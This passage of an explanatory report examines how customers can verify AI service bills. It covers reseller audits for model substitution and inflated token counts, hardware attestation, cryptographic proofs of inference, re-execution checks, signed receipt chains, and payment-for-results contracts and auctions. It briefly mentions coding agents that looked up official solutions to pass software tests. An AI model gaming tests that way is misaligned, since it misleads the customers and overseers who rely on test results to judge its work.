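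In October 2026, the most recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of two current models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with questions that the real models usually get right and cheaper ones often get wrong. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), and the researchers did not choose the resellers at random.

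Passing this test is weak evidence of honesty. In a simulation where OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna secretly answered a quarter of the requests for Astra, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. Wu and colleagues also repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model, and seven had gained or lost a flag. Some of those changes may be noise, but a customer who checks a reseller once can't assume it will behave the same way next month.

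### Errors in the bills

Lin and colleagues also checked whether resellers charged the correct amount for the tokens they reported. They held the same 25-turn conversation five times on each service and multiplied the reported token counts by the published prices. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten resellers charged exactly the expected amount. One charged 7.6% too much and another 62.8% too much, $11.09 instead of $6.81. This check, which any customer could do, takes the reported token counts as given, so the 62.8% is a discrepancy in the price and not evidence of false counts or longer answers.

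OpenAI treated almost half of the input in these conversations as cached and charged less for it. Seven of the ten resellers reported no cached input, so their customers paid the full input price for text that OpenAI would have discounted.

Wu and colleagues compared the input counts for identical requests. Five of the 20 resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. On one question, the official count was 36 tokens and a reseller's was 4,418. That reseller charged less than a fifth of OpenAI's November price per token. Its output was much cheaper than OpenAI's, but its input charge for the question was about 0.09 cents, compared with 0.03 cents at OpenAI's price.

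The researchers could read this reseller's account balance before and after the test, and the deduction matched the inflated counts to the cent. They could not tell where the extra tokens came from. The reseller may have covertly lengthened the input by adding a long hidden prompt to each request, or it may have changed the count. One of the other resellers seems to have wrapped requests in the instructions of a coding assistant, which would explain its surplus of about 60,000 tokens without any intention to overcharge.

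### Signs of longer answers

None of the three field audits set out to detect covert lengthening, but two recorded how much output the resellers billed or delivered. In an early measurement, Zhang and colleagues applied OpenAI's prices to the tokens GPT-5 used on a set of science questions, and the total was $14.84 on the official service and between $5.35 and $7.77 on the three resellers. The researchers treat these figures as background, but the lower totals suggest that the resellers' customers got less reasoning, not more.

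The GPT-4o conversations in Lin and colleagues' study are closer to a test of length, because every reseller received the same messages. OpenAI's service reported 201,060 output tokens. Nine resellers reported between 2% fewer and 13% more. The tenth reported 365,097 tokens, or 82% more, and charged exactly its published prices for them, so it passed the billing check.

A reseller could produce a record like this by secretly lengthening its answers, over-reporting its tokens, or running a more verbose model. The published figures do not show which of these happened, and the researchers do not discuss the difference. Comparing the text of the answers with OpenAI's would at least show whether the extra output existed.

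Customers who can use both a reseller and the official service could make this comparison themselves. They would send the same few hundred questions to each, with the same settings, and compare the average answer length. If the length of an answer typically varies by 29% between identical requests, as Chen and colleagues found for reasoning, customers could use 200 questions to measure the difference to within about 3%. They could then detect lengthening of 10%, which the paired audit would miss.

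Many customers use resellers because they cannot get official access, which this check requires. The check also works only if the official service does not lengthen its own answers. If the company that built the model were lengthening them, the reseller's answers would be just as long, and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

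## Tying the bill to the computation that was run

Large over-reporting got past the audits of hidden reasoning because the provider wrote the evidence. There are three kinds of evidence that a provider could not simply make up: a signed statement from protected hardware about the program it ran, a cryptographic proof that a computation took place, and the result of an outside party running the request again.

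### Attestation by protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Attestation is signed evidence from such hardware about which program ran and what it did. An auditor sends a random number so the provider cannot reuse an old reply. The hardware computes a hash of the program, then signs the hash and the random number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the hash matches a program the auditor has approved, and that program counts the tokens and signs the count inside the sealed area, the provider cannot change the count afterwards.

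This adds little overhead compared with the alternatives. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips. But the method ties the provider to particular hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that it does not extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium.

The buyer still has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware. The buyer also has to trust whoever approved the program, because a matching hash does not show that the program counts correctly. Physical access is another weakness. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Nvidia's own paper on the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the chip's protection. If the provider runs its own data centre, the company being audited is best placed to attempt such an attack.

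### Proving the computation

A provider can use a cryptographic proof instead of a trusted chip. It first publishes a commitment to its model, which is a short code computed from the weights, similar to the root of CoIn's hash tree. With each answer, it can then supply a proof file that anyone can check against the commitment, the question and the answer.

Checking is far quicker than repeating the computation because two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree at no more than *d* points. The provider expresses the steps of the computation as equations between polynomials, and if a step is false, the two sides are different polynomials. If *d* is 3 and the checker tests the equation at one of 1,000 points, chosen at random, a false equation passes at most 0.3% of the time. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws the points from about 2¹²⁴ numbers, which makes it practically impossible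 for a false equation to pass.

The method requires exact arithmetic, but models normally run on rounded numbers, for which (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Solberg therefore proves the computation of an integer version of each model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's most likely next token matched the ordinary version's at 86.3% of positions in a test text. A provider would have to serve the integer version, since a proof about that version gives little assurance about an answer from the ordinary one.

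Sable comes closest to checking a bill because its proof covers every generated token and the rule that ended the answer. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The proof for Qwen2.5-32B is 135 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. But each proof reveals some of the model's internal values, and about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. Solberg intends the system for open-weight models and for auditors.

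FlashProve, a research prototype Anthropic released in November 2026, keeps the weights secret. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Producing the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as an ordinary service needs.

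By default, though, FlashProve checks only one token per request, which gives evidence of which model answered but not of how many tokens it generated. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this took no measurable extra time. The setting needs the looser standard because ordinary services do not run the integer model. Of 192 stored replies from conventional software, none matched the integer model's top choice at every position.

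Proving has become much faster. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, quote an estimate that the 2024 system zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate exaggerates the gap between zkLLM and newer systems because it assumes a separate proof for each token. Even so, Solberg measures a 40- to 64-fold improvement over zkLLM per parameter and token.

Other methods save time by checking only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to a record of the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the network. A full zkLLM proof for a model of similar size took 388 seconds. The revealed values include some of the model's weights, which a company with a secret model would be reluctant to share.

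### Running the request again

A third party with a copy of the model can repeat the request and compare the results. But honest runs differ, because models choose tokens partly at random and because tiny rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one request produced 80 different answers, even though the software always took the most likely token.

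They remove most of this variation by having the provider and the checker share a seed, a number that determines all the random choices. At each step, the software picks the token *i* with the highest value of

*score*ᵢ + *T* × *noise*ᵢ

where the score comes from the model, the noise comes from the seed, and *T* is the temperature. The checker feeds the question and the finished answer through its own copy of the model, works out which token it would have picked at each position, and measures how far the provider's token fell short. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The provider does no extra work, and the checker's pass can run three to five times as fast as generation because it processes many tokens at once.

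This should expose the false splits described earlier. If the model and seed lead to "Dam" and the provider reports "Da", the checker finds a mismatch. A bill padded this way throughout would contain far more mismatches than rounding could cause. The check depends on the shared seed. Some other methods instead compare fingerprints of the model's internal values, which confirms only that the values fit the text. As with CoIn, a provider could supply genuine fingerprints of filler and bill for it.

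*EigenAI* (2026) removes the remaining differences by making the software produce bit-identical results when a request is repeated, so checking whether the results match can settle a dispute. But whoever repeats the request needs the weights, the full text and the seed. Customers of a closed model have none of these for its hidden reasoning, so the provider would have to give them to an auditor it trusted.

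| Evidence | What it shows | Who can check it | Cost | What the buyer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | An approved program ran and signed the count | Anyone who accepts the manufacturer's keys | About 20% on H100 chips | The chip, its physical security and the program's reviewers |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed model produced the tokens that the proof covers | Anyone with the proof, or only an auditor if it leaks weights | 41 to 94 times the model's own work in recent systems | The cryptography and the checking software |
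| Re-execution | A trusted copy would have picked nearly the same tokens | Someone with the weights, text and seed | One more pass through the model | The party that repeats the request |

### Proving a few requests instead of all

If a provider cannot predict which requests it will have to provide proof for, it has a reason to be honest about all of them. IMMACULATE, from February 2026, relies on this. The provider first publishes a hash of its model at full numerical precision. For every request, it records the scores from which the model picked each token, then returns the answer, the token count and a hash of that record. The record is about a kilobyte per token, and the provider can delete it after an agreed time.

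An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. It identifies itself and demands a proof only after it has the answer, the count and the hash, when the provider can no longer change its record. The proof has to establish that

- the chosen tokens follow from the recorded scores;
- the answer and the billed count match that sequence of choices;
- the full-precision model, made to follow the same choices, gives scores at a stated distance from the recorded ones.

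Following the same choices prevents one small rounding difference from sending the two runs in different directions. The auditor can then separate honest noise from cheating by the size of the distance. One measure is

*Distance* = ½ × (|*p*₁ − *p*₁\*| + |*p*₂ − *p*₂\*| + …)

where each *p* is the probability of a candidate token in the model that ran, and each *p*\* is its probability in the full-precision model. If one gives two candidates 60% and 40% and the other gives them 62% and 38%, the distance is 0.02. The table shows how often it exceeded 0.1.

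| What the provider ran | Llama 3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The advertised model at normal precision | 0.017% | 0.17% |
| The same model at reduced precision | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| A smaller model | 11% | 28% |

The auditor flags a request when too many of its tokens exceed a chosen distance. Guo and colleagues chose limits that they estimate would cause fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 honest requests. With those limits, the test flagged 42 to 99% of requests answered by a smaller model, but only 1.3 to 10.3% of those answered at reduced precision.

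Even a weak test can be enough when the auditor repeats it. If the provider cheats on a share *f* of requests and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of requests cheated on | 30 checked | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26.0% | 95.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 25.9% | 95.0% |

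The formula assumes that the test detects cheating whenever it checks a request on which the provider cheated. If it detects only 1% of these cases, a provider that cheats on 10% of requests is as hard to catch as one that cheats on 0.1% under a perfect test. The auditor then needs to check about 3,000 requests, and Guo and colleagues propose checking that many each day. To protect honest providers, they would tolerate up to three flags a day. The cheating provider would exceed that limit on about 35% of days, so its chance of staying within it every day for a month is around two in a million.

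False token counts should be easier to catch than reduced precision, because the proof checks the billed count exactly against the recorded choices. Guo and colleagues did not test this, but they argue that over-reporting is a form of model substitution, since the invented tokens amount to steps the advertised model never ran.

Recording and hashing the scores reduced throughput by 0.3 to 1.0%. Checking an audited request takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original run. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, 3,000 such checks add at most 0.27% to total running time. For one that handles a million, they could take 2.7 times as long as all its ordinary work, because a smaller service needs just as many checks. Searching for false counts alone, which might need only 30 checks, would be practical for small providers, but searching for subtle changes in precision would not.

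The prototype also relies on trusted hardware more than its description suggests. It runs the check in the protected area of an ordinary processor instead of using a mathematical proof. The provider therefore doesn't have to buy protected AI chips, but the auditor still has to trust a chip maker.

Song's FlashProve-Next applies the same sampling formula to random pieces of the computation within a single answer, and its proofs cover hidden reasoning without revealing it. It needs many more samples than a live audit would, because a provider working in private could discard any proof that exposed cheating and try again. To keep the risk below one in a trillion over 2⁶⁴ attempts, the system checks 105 pieces from each of three pools. At that setting, however, just under half the generated tokens in every answer could break the rules and the answer would still pass. Lowering that share to a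 tenth takes 691 pieces per pool. The system is at an early stage, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

### One call billed twice

When an AI agent uses several models for one job, its software calls the models, a broker chooses a provider for each call, and the customer receives a single total. That total can be wrong even if every receipt behind it is genuine.

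Suppose a customer authorises two calls, at one unit per input token and two per output token. One call uses 41 input and 12 output tokens and costs 65 units. The other uses 72 input and 13 output tokens and costs 98, so the bill should be 163. The broker drops the receipt for the cheaper call and submits the other one twice, for a total of 196, or 20% too much. The number of calls is right, both signatures are valid and the sum is correct, so an auditor who examines each receipt separately would find nothing wrong.

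In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du and colleagues present TokenProv, which catches this by tracing each call from the customer's order to the bill.

1. The customer signs an authorisation that names the permitted models, providers and pricing rules, and limits the number of calls and the total spending.
2. Each call gets its own identifier. When the agent's software passes it to the broker, both sign a record, and the broker and the provider do the same at the next step. Each party keeps a copy.
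3. The provider signs a receipt that lists input, cached input, reasoning and output tokens, and the charge.
4. The auditor matches the calls that providers accepted with the receipts on the bill. Every accepted call must have exactly one receipt, and no receipt may lack an accepted call.
5. The auditor recalculates the total from the receipts and the agreed prices, and compares it with the amount on the customer's bill.

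In the example, the 98-unit call has two receipts and the 65-unit call has none, so the bill fails at step 4. The broker cannot hide the missing call by withholding its own records, because the provider can send its signed copy straight to the auditor.

In tests, TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds, although every record in them carried a valid signature. A simpler log of signed records accepted the first attempt in each of 100 trials. A stronger log that also checked two-sided records and matched receipts rejected every attempt too, which suggests that those two checks provide most of the protection.

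The overhead is small. Services ran at 94.4 to 107.4% of their normal throughput, with the figures above 100% reflecting variation on shared hardware. The bookkeeping added 54 to 66 milliseconds while a request was in progress, compared with the many seconds a typical eight-call request took. The evidence for one request took up about 140 KiB, or roughly 140 gigabytes for a million requests.

These figures apply when providers only sign their receipts. A signature stops a provider from changing its count later, but, as Song observes of receipts in general, the signer is the party the buyer wants to catch cheating. TokenProv's design allows for stronger evidence, either attestation or a proof that ties the count to the model's run. The proofs its designers tested cover only the arithmetic of the charge and its link to the request, and take about 0.15 seconds per call. A proof of the model's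 run would add overhead like Sable's.

Providers can postpone the proofs until someone asks for an audit. For an eight-call request, this cut the protocol's work during the request from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. Producing the proofs later took about the same total work, so postponing them saves work only on requests that nobody audits.

Some collusion defeats the scheme. If the broker and the provider conspire, the agent software's signed records can expose them. If the agent software and the broker together hide a call, or all three parties agree on a consistent false account, the bill passes the audit, as it did in all 500 trials of each case. A company that sells a coding agent running on its own model, without an outside broker, is all three parties, so records signed by both sides of a hand-over add little. The customer again depends on attestation or a proof of the run.

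### From prototypes to approved meters

Proofs of this kind are still at the research stage. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that none of the four vendors it studied offered cryptographic proofs of a model's output as a product. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that neither Anthropic nor other laboratories currently plan to deploy FlashProve. A summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, however, describes real-time proofs for leading models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

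Anthropic sees a commercial use for tools that confirm a model's identity. Its announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), mentions integrity guarantees for customers and tools for auditors and regulators. A provider that could prove its token counts might win business from customers who distrust resellers. But it would have to serve a slower or slightly different model, or pay for the proofs, and few customers have voiced suspicion about the counts.

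Older trades rely on the law to ensure that bills match what was supplied. The European Union's Measuring Instruments Directive of 2014 requires devices such as electricity meters, fuel pumps and taximeters to pass an assessment before they go on the market. The directive as adopted lists physical instruments and does not include software that counts tokens.

If such rules were extended to tokens, a useful standard would have to set a fixed unit as well as a test for the counter. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy whoever sells it, but each AI company defines its own token and can change the definition, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7.

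### An accurate meter and a long route

A verified token count doesn't show that all the tokens were needed, just as an accurate meter doesn't show that the Athens taxi drivers took the shortest route. Sable can prove that a model generated 3,000 reasoning tokens and stopped according to its rules. It can't prove that the model needed more than 2,000, because that depends on how a shorter run would have turned out.

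Guo and colleagues exclude cheating that raises the provider's own computing costs, so covert lengthening falls outside their system's scope. TokenProv's designers acknowledge that a correctly billed job "may contain redundant calls".

FlashProve-Next goes a little further, because the provider commits to its hidden instructions as well as its weights. If the provider later added an instruction to write at greater length, the proof would fail. But the buyer can't see these instructions, so a provider could include the same one from the start and still produce a valid proof for every answer. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, the customer would then pay 12 cents for reasoning that might have cost 8 without that instruction.

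## Ways of paying that change the incentive

Even when tokens are counted accurately, a provider earns more when its model writes more. Changing what the customer pays for can remove that incentive. Every payment rule rewards the seller for doing more of something and determines who pays when an answer turns out long or useless. Token billing rewards length, and the customer pays for the long or useless answers. A fixed price per character removes the gain from misreporting how text was split into tokens, but it still rewards length. Flat fees, payment for results and auctions each change what the seller is rewarded for, while limits set by the buyer keep the existing reward but cap how much the buyer can be charged.

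### Flat fees and the size of the allowance

Under a flat fee, the provider profits by supplying less. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, put this in one line. If the payment depends only on how long the customer stays, the provider's profit over *T* tasks is

*Profit* = *payment* − *cT*

where *c* is the cost of each task. The model with the lowest *c* always earns the most, however poor its answers are, until customers leave.

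Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) also warn in *Teaming Up with AI* that subscriptions can lead providers to settle for lower quality. As preliminary evidence, they cite Anthropic's reduction of the default effort in Claude Code, which they interpret as raising the company's profit at its users' expense. They did not measure that profit, and Anthropic soon restored the higher default.

Most subscriptions also limit how much a customer can use, which changes the provider's incentive with heavy users. Suppose the earlier subscriber, who pays $20 a month for 1,000 answers, now has an allowance of 2 million tokens, which cost the provider $12 to generate. If the answers grow from 2,000 tokens to 3,000, the allowance runs out after about 667 answers. The provider still spends $12, so it no longer saves money by keeping answers short.

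If the subscriber then buys the remaining 333 answers at $10 per million tokens, the provider collects another $10 and its monthly profit rises from $8 to $12. A subscription that sells extra usage by the token therefore rewards longer answers again once the allowance runs out. The provider could make more by halving the allowance, which would save $6 on every subscriber who used it all.

A dispute over the size of such allowances has reached a federal court in California. Anthropic sells individual subscriptions called Pro ($17 to $20 a month), Max 5x ($100) and Max 20x ($200). It advertised the Max plans as offering 5 or 20 times more usage than Pro. Karl Kahn, a Max 20x subscriber, sued in June 2026, and a second subscriber, Solomon Smith, later joined the case.

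*Kahn v Anthropic PBC COMPLAINT* (2026) relies on emails that Anthropic sent in July 2025, when it announced weekly limits. Each group of subscribers received only the figures for its own plan. The table combines these figures for Claude Sonnet 4. The last column divides the monthly price by the lower number of weekly hours, using $20 for Pro.

| Plan | Monthly price | Expected hours per week | Multiple of Pro | Monthly price per weekly hour |
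|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 40–80 | 1 | $0.50 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140–280 | 3.5 | $0.71 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240–480 | 6 | $0.83 |

By these figures, the most expensive plan charged the most per hour, although Anthropic's sales page advertised it as a 50% saving.

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case and argued that it had "never promised" fixed usage rates, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. It also argued that customers would understand the 5x and 20x multiples to apply to each session. Max subscribers get 5 or 20 times as much usage as Pro subscribers in each five-hour session, but their weekly caps are not 5 or 20 times as high.

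On 6 November 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let the main claims against Anthropic proceed. They allege deceptive advertising under California's consumer law, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. The judge dismissed other claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* (Atkins, 2026) quotes the ruling as calling the advertising "plausibly misleading". The help page that explained the session limits was two links away from the main sales pages, and customers could pay without opening it, according to Infobae's *Juez permitió seguir una demanda contra Anthropic por la publicidad* (2026). The court has not decided whether the advertising actually misled anyone, and it has not certified a class of subscribers.

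The plaintiffs argued that Anthropic acted unfairly by changing usage limits during a billing period. Infobae reports that the judge dismissed this claim because Anthropic's terms allow such changes and Max subscribers still received more weekly usage than Pro subscribers. The claim matters more for the incentive than those that survived, because under terms like these a provider can reduce the usage it provides while keeping the price fixed.

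Subscribers would also struggle to measure a reduction in their allowance. According to the complaint, Anthropic shows them what percentage of their weekly limit they have used, but not how many tokens, hours or queries that represents. Someone whose allowance runs out on Thursday instead of Saturday cannot tell whether it shrank, the answers grew longer or the work was harder.

### Paying for answers that pass

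A customer can instead pay according to how good the answer is. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, study such contracts as a remedy for model substitution. The customer announces a payment for each quality score, the provider privately chooses a model, and an automatic evaluator, such as a set of software tests or another language model, scores the answer. Payments can be zero but never negative, so the customer cannot fine the provider for bad work.

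Suppose a strong model passes the customer's tests 90% of the time and costs the provider 5 cents per task, while a cheap model passes 50% of the time and costs 1 cent. If the customer pays a fixed 6 cents per answer, the provider earns 1 cent with the strong model and 5 cents with the cheap one. Now suppose the customer pays *t* cents for a pass and nothing for a failure. The provider does at least as well with the strong model if

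0.9*t* − 5 ≥ 0.5*t* − 1

which means that *t* must be at least 10 cents. The next table compares the two contracts.

| Model | Profit at a fixed 6¢ | Average payment at 10¢ per pass | Profit at 10¢ per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1¢ | 9¢ | 4¢ |
| Cheap | 5¢ | 5¢ | 4¢ |

At a payment of exactly 10 cents, the two models are equally profitable, and any higher payment makes the strong one more profitable. The customer pays 9 cents on average for work that costs 5 cents. The extra 4 cents is needed because the customer can't see which model ran.

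Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen prove that the best contract has the same form as a statistical test. The pass mark works as a test of which model produced the answer, and it can be wrong in two ways. The cheap model may pass (a false positive, with probability *FP*), or the strong one may fail (a false negative, with probability *FN*). If *b* is the most that the provider could save by switching models, the smallest top payment that keeps it honest is

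*Top payment* = *b* ÷ (1 − *FP* − *FN*)

In the example, this is 4 ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.1), or 10 cents. The customer needs to know only an upper limit on the saving, not the provider's exact costs. If the customer guesses that the saving is 5 cents instead of 4, the payment rises to 12.5 cents and the provider still prefers the strong model.

By the same formula, such contracts become expensive when the cheap model passes nearly as often as the better one. If the cheap model passed 80% of the time, the customer would have to offer 40 cents per pass, or 36 cents on average, to raise the pass rate to 90%. Many customers would do better to order the cheap model themselves.

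The researchers found the same pattern with real pass rates. They designed contracts for three sizes of Code Llama, an open-weight programming model, on two sets of coding problems. Payments had to be higher for the easier set because the largest model's lead over the smaller ones was narrower on those problems. Not knowing the provider's exact costs raised the payments by about 15% on both sets.

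Payment for results removes the direct reward for length, because the provider bears the cost of every token and collects the same 10 cents for a passing answer whether it used 2,000 tokens or 20,000. The provider may now reason too little. It will spend another cent on reasoning only if this raises the pass rate by more than 10 percentage points. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents to the customer, the extra cent is worth spending for any gain above 2 points. The two thresholds match only if the customer pays the full 50 cents per pass, which would leave the customer with no net benefit from the service.

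Payment for results also moves the risk of failure to the provider, which still has to pay for computation that earns nothing. Providers may want compensation for this. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen designed contracts for a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. The contract with the lowest average payment, equivalent to $4.82 per million tokens, paid only for answers of the highest quality, and its payments had a standard deviation of $5.98. A steadier contract paid nothing for the worst answers, a base rate for most and a bonus for the best. It reduced the standard deviation to $1.83 but raised the average payment to $5.48.

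All these contracts depend on the evaluator. Automated judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a contract based on their scores could bring back the reward for padding. Software tests avoid that bias but have other weaknesses. The coding agents that looked up official solutions exploited one of them, and a provider paid per pass has no reason to stop its model from doing the same.

### Checking only some of the answers

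Good evaluation can cost more than the answer. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a strong model does work worth $2 to the customer at a cost of $1, while a cheap model does worthless work for free. An inspection that tells them apart costs another $1. To get the good work, the customer has to spend $1 on the inspection and pay the provider $1, which adds up to the full value of the work.

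The paper proposes checking a cheap signal first and inspecting further only when the signal makes it worthwhile. In one experiment, the provider could answer 805 general questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The cheap signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The expensive inspection compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, at the cost of a human evaluation. The researchers assumed that an answer was worth $2 to the customer if it won this comparison.

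The best contract required inspecting only short answers. It paid 47 cents for each short answer that won and 3 cents for each long answer. These payments made GPT-4o the provider's most profitable choice and left the customer with an average benefit of $1.00 per question, 14% more than the next-best contract, which based payment on length alone.

This contract penalises length only because length helped identify the model. GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, although it cost less to run. In the experiment, the provider could only choose between the three models, but a real provider could also instruct the cheap one to write briefly, which would make length a much weaker sign of which model had run.

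The second experiment used 500 software bugs and six OpenAI models. The customer ran two tests on each proposed repair and then decided whether to run eight more. When tests were cheap, it was best to run the extra eight if the first two had passed, to confirm the success. When tests cost more, it was better to run the extra eight only if the first two had failed. At still higher costs, it was best to stop after two.

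A customer could save more by inspecting at random. Instead of inspecting every output and paying a 40-cent bonus for each one that passes, the customer could inspect one in a hundred and pay $40 if it passes. The provider's average reward would be the same, with only 1% as many inspections. In theory, the customer could keep making inspections rarer and bonuses larger until inspections cost almost nothing, but few providers would accept such a lottery. The researchers therefore also study contracts in which an inspection can only reduce the payment, as when a closer look at some code reveals a security flaw.

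### When the customer can leave

Most AI customers can stop whenever they like, and Velasevic and colleagues show that this can cause contracts to fail that would otherwise work. Suppose a customer wants one difficult problem solved and will leave after the first success. Under the contract at 10 cents per pass, the provider receives one payment, whichever model it uses. The strong model needs 1.1 attempts on average and costs 5.6 cents in total. The cheap model needs two attempts but costs 2 cents in total, so the provider earns 8 cents with it instead of 4.4.

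This happens whenever the ratio of the two models' costs per attempt exceeds the ratio of their success rates. Here the strong model costs five times as much per attempt but succeeds only 1.8 times as often. Velasevic and colleagues found such a case on a public leaderboard of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50%, a ratio of 1.22, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run. A customer who can recognise a success easily and isn't in a hurry may not mind, since the problem gets solved for the same 10 cents. The contract does more harm when each attempt takes hours or a failed attempt causes damage.

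Under another contract, the customer pays a large sum only if every task succeeds. This is the cheapest way to secure good work over a fixed number of tasks, but it fails if the customer leaves after the first failed task, because the provider then never gets paid and has no reason to use anything but the cheap model.

The contract that survives all these exits pays a fixed sum if the record of successes and failures is at least as likely under the strong model as under the cheap one. It uses the ratio

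*M* = *probability of the record with the cheap model* ÷ *probability with the strong model*

and pays when *M* is 1 or less. With pass rates of 90% and 50%, each success multiplies *M* by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 0.56, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. The provider therefore needs about three successes to make up for each failure. If the customer leaves after ten tasks, eight successes earn the payment (*M* is 0.23) and seven do not (*M* is 2.0). The strong model would reach eight about 93% of the time and the cheap one about 5%.

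No matter when the customer leaves, the payment has to be large enough to outweigh what the provider could save by using the cheap model. This condition only makes the strong model a better choice for the provider than the cheap one. The provider would also want its costs covered, perhaps by a fixed fee at the start.

To calculate *M*, the customer has to know both models' pass rates. An alternative needs only a promised level of quality. It keeps a running total of the evidence that the provider has fallen short of that level, much like the token-count audit described earlier, and the provider loses its payment if the total passes a threshold. The parties can set the threshold so that a provider that keeps its promise has at most, say, a 5% chance of losing its payment. Reducing that chance means the customer has to pay more.

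Velasevic and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme assumes a customer with enough bargaining power to dictate terms. A large hospital group might have that power, but someone with a $20 subscription doesn't.

### Fees for results in the market

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report that several prominent AI providers now promote payment for results. They cite Amazon's 2026 guidance on the economics of AI agents, which suggests that a company using AI for recruitment could pay one amount for each candidate successfully screened and another for each hire. Talgam-Cohen co-wrote two of the papers on performance contracts and favours the approach, but the chapter does not predict that it will prevail. Payment for computation may remain the norm if providers compete mainly on performance. If a few companies dominate the market, only the largest customers may be able to negotiate payment by outcome.

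Both sides first have to agree on what counts as a result. Suppose a shop pays an AI service 50 cents for each customer query it resolves. Out of 1,000 queries, the service answers 600 correctly and passes 250 to the shop's staff, and in the other 150 the customer gives up and stops replying. If the contract counts silence as a resolution, the bill is $375 instead of $300. This 25% excess has the same effect as over-reporting tokens, although the bill is accurate under the contract. The shop could require customers to confirm that the problem was solved, but many satisfied customers never reply, so the service would go unpaid for good work.

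Results also depend on things the provider doesn't control. A recruitment agent may find excellent candidates who reject the salary. A provider that expects such losses will charge more for each success, or accept only customers whose tasks look easy.

### An auction for each task

*Test-Time Compute Games*, the paper that modelled competition between providers, proposes replacing token prices with an auction. A customer sends a platform a small set of sample questions for a task. Each provider chooses how much compute to use, estimates the quality it can deliver, and bids that quality along with a price. The platform gives the task to the provider that offers the most value, which is quality minus price. The customer then pays

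*Payment* = *winner's quality* − *runner-up's value*

with quality measured in money. Because the providers are competing to sell and the second-best bid determines the payment, economists call this a reverse second-price auction.

The earlier example of two providers shows how it works. The table assumes that each provider bids its true cost.

| Provider and mode | Worth to buyer | Cost and bid | Value offered |
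|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | $1.40 | $0.25 | $1.15 |
| Provider 1, high | $1.80 | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Provider 2, low | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Provider 2, high | $1.90 | $10.00 | −$8.10 |

Each provider enters its low mode, which offers more value. Provider 1 wins and receives $1.40 − $0.50, or 90 cents, for a profit of 65 cents. If it had entered its high mode, which it chose under token billing, it would have received $1.30 but made a profit of only 30 cents.

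The auction has this effect because the winner's profit equals its quality minus its cost, minus the runner-up's value. The winner can't change the runner-up's value, so it earns the most by choosing the compute level with the largest gap between quality and cost. That level also produces the most total welfare.

A provider should bid its true cost for the same reason. The bid decides who wins but doesn't affect what the winner receives. If Provider 1 bid 80 cents instead of 25, it would still win and receive 90 cents. If it bid 95 cents, it would offer only 45 cents of value, lose to Provider 2 and give up a profit of 65 cents. Bidding below cost doesn't help either. Provider 2 could win with its high mode by bidding less than 75 cents, but it would receive only 75 cents for work that costs $10.

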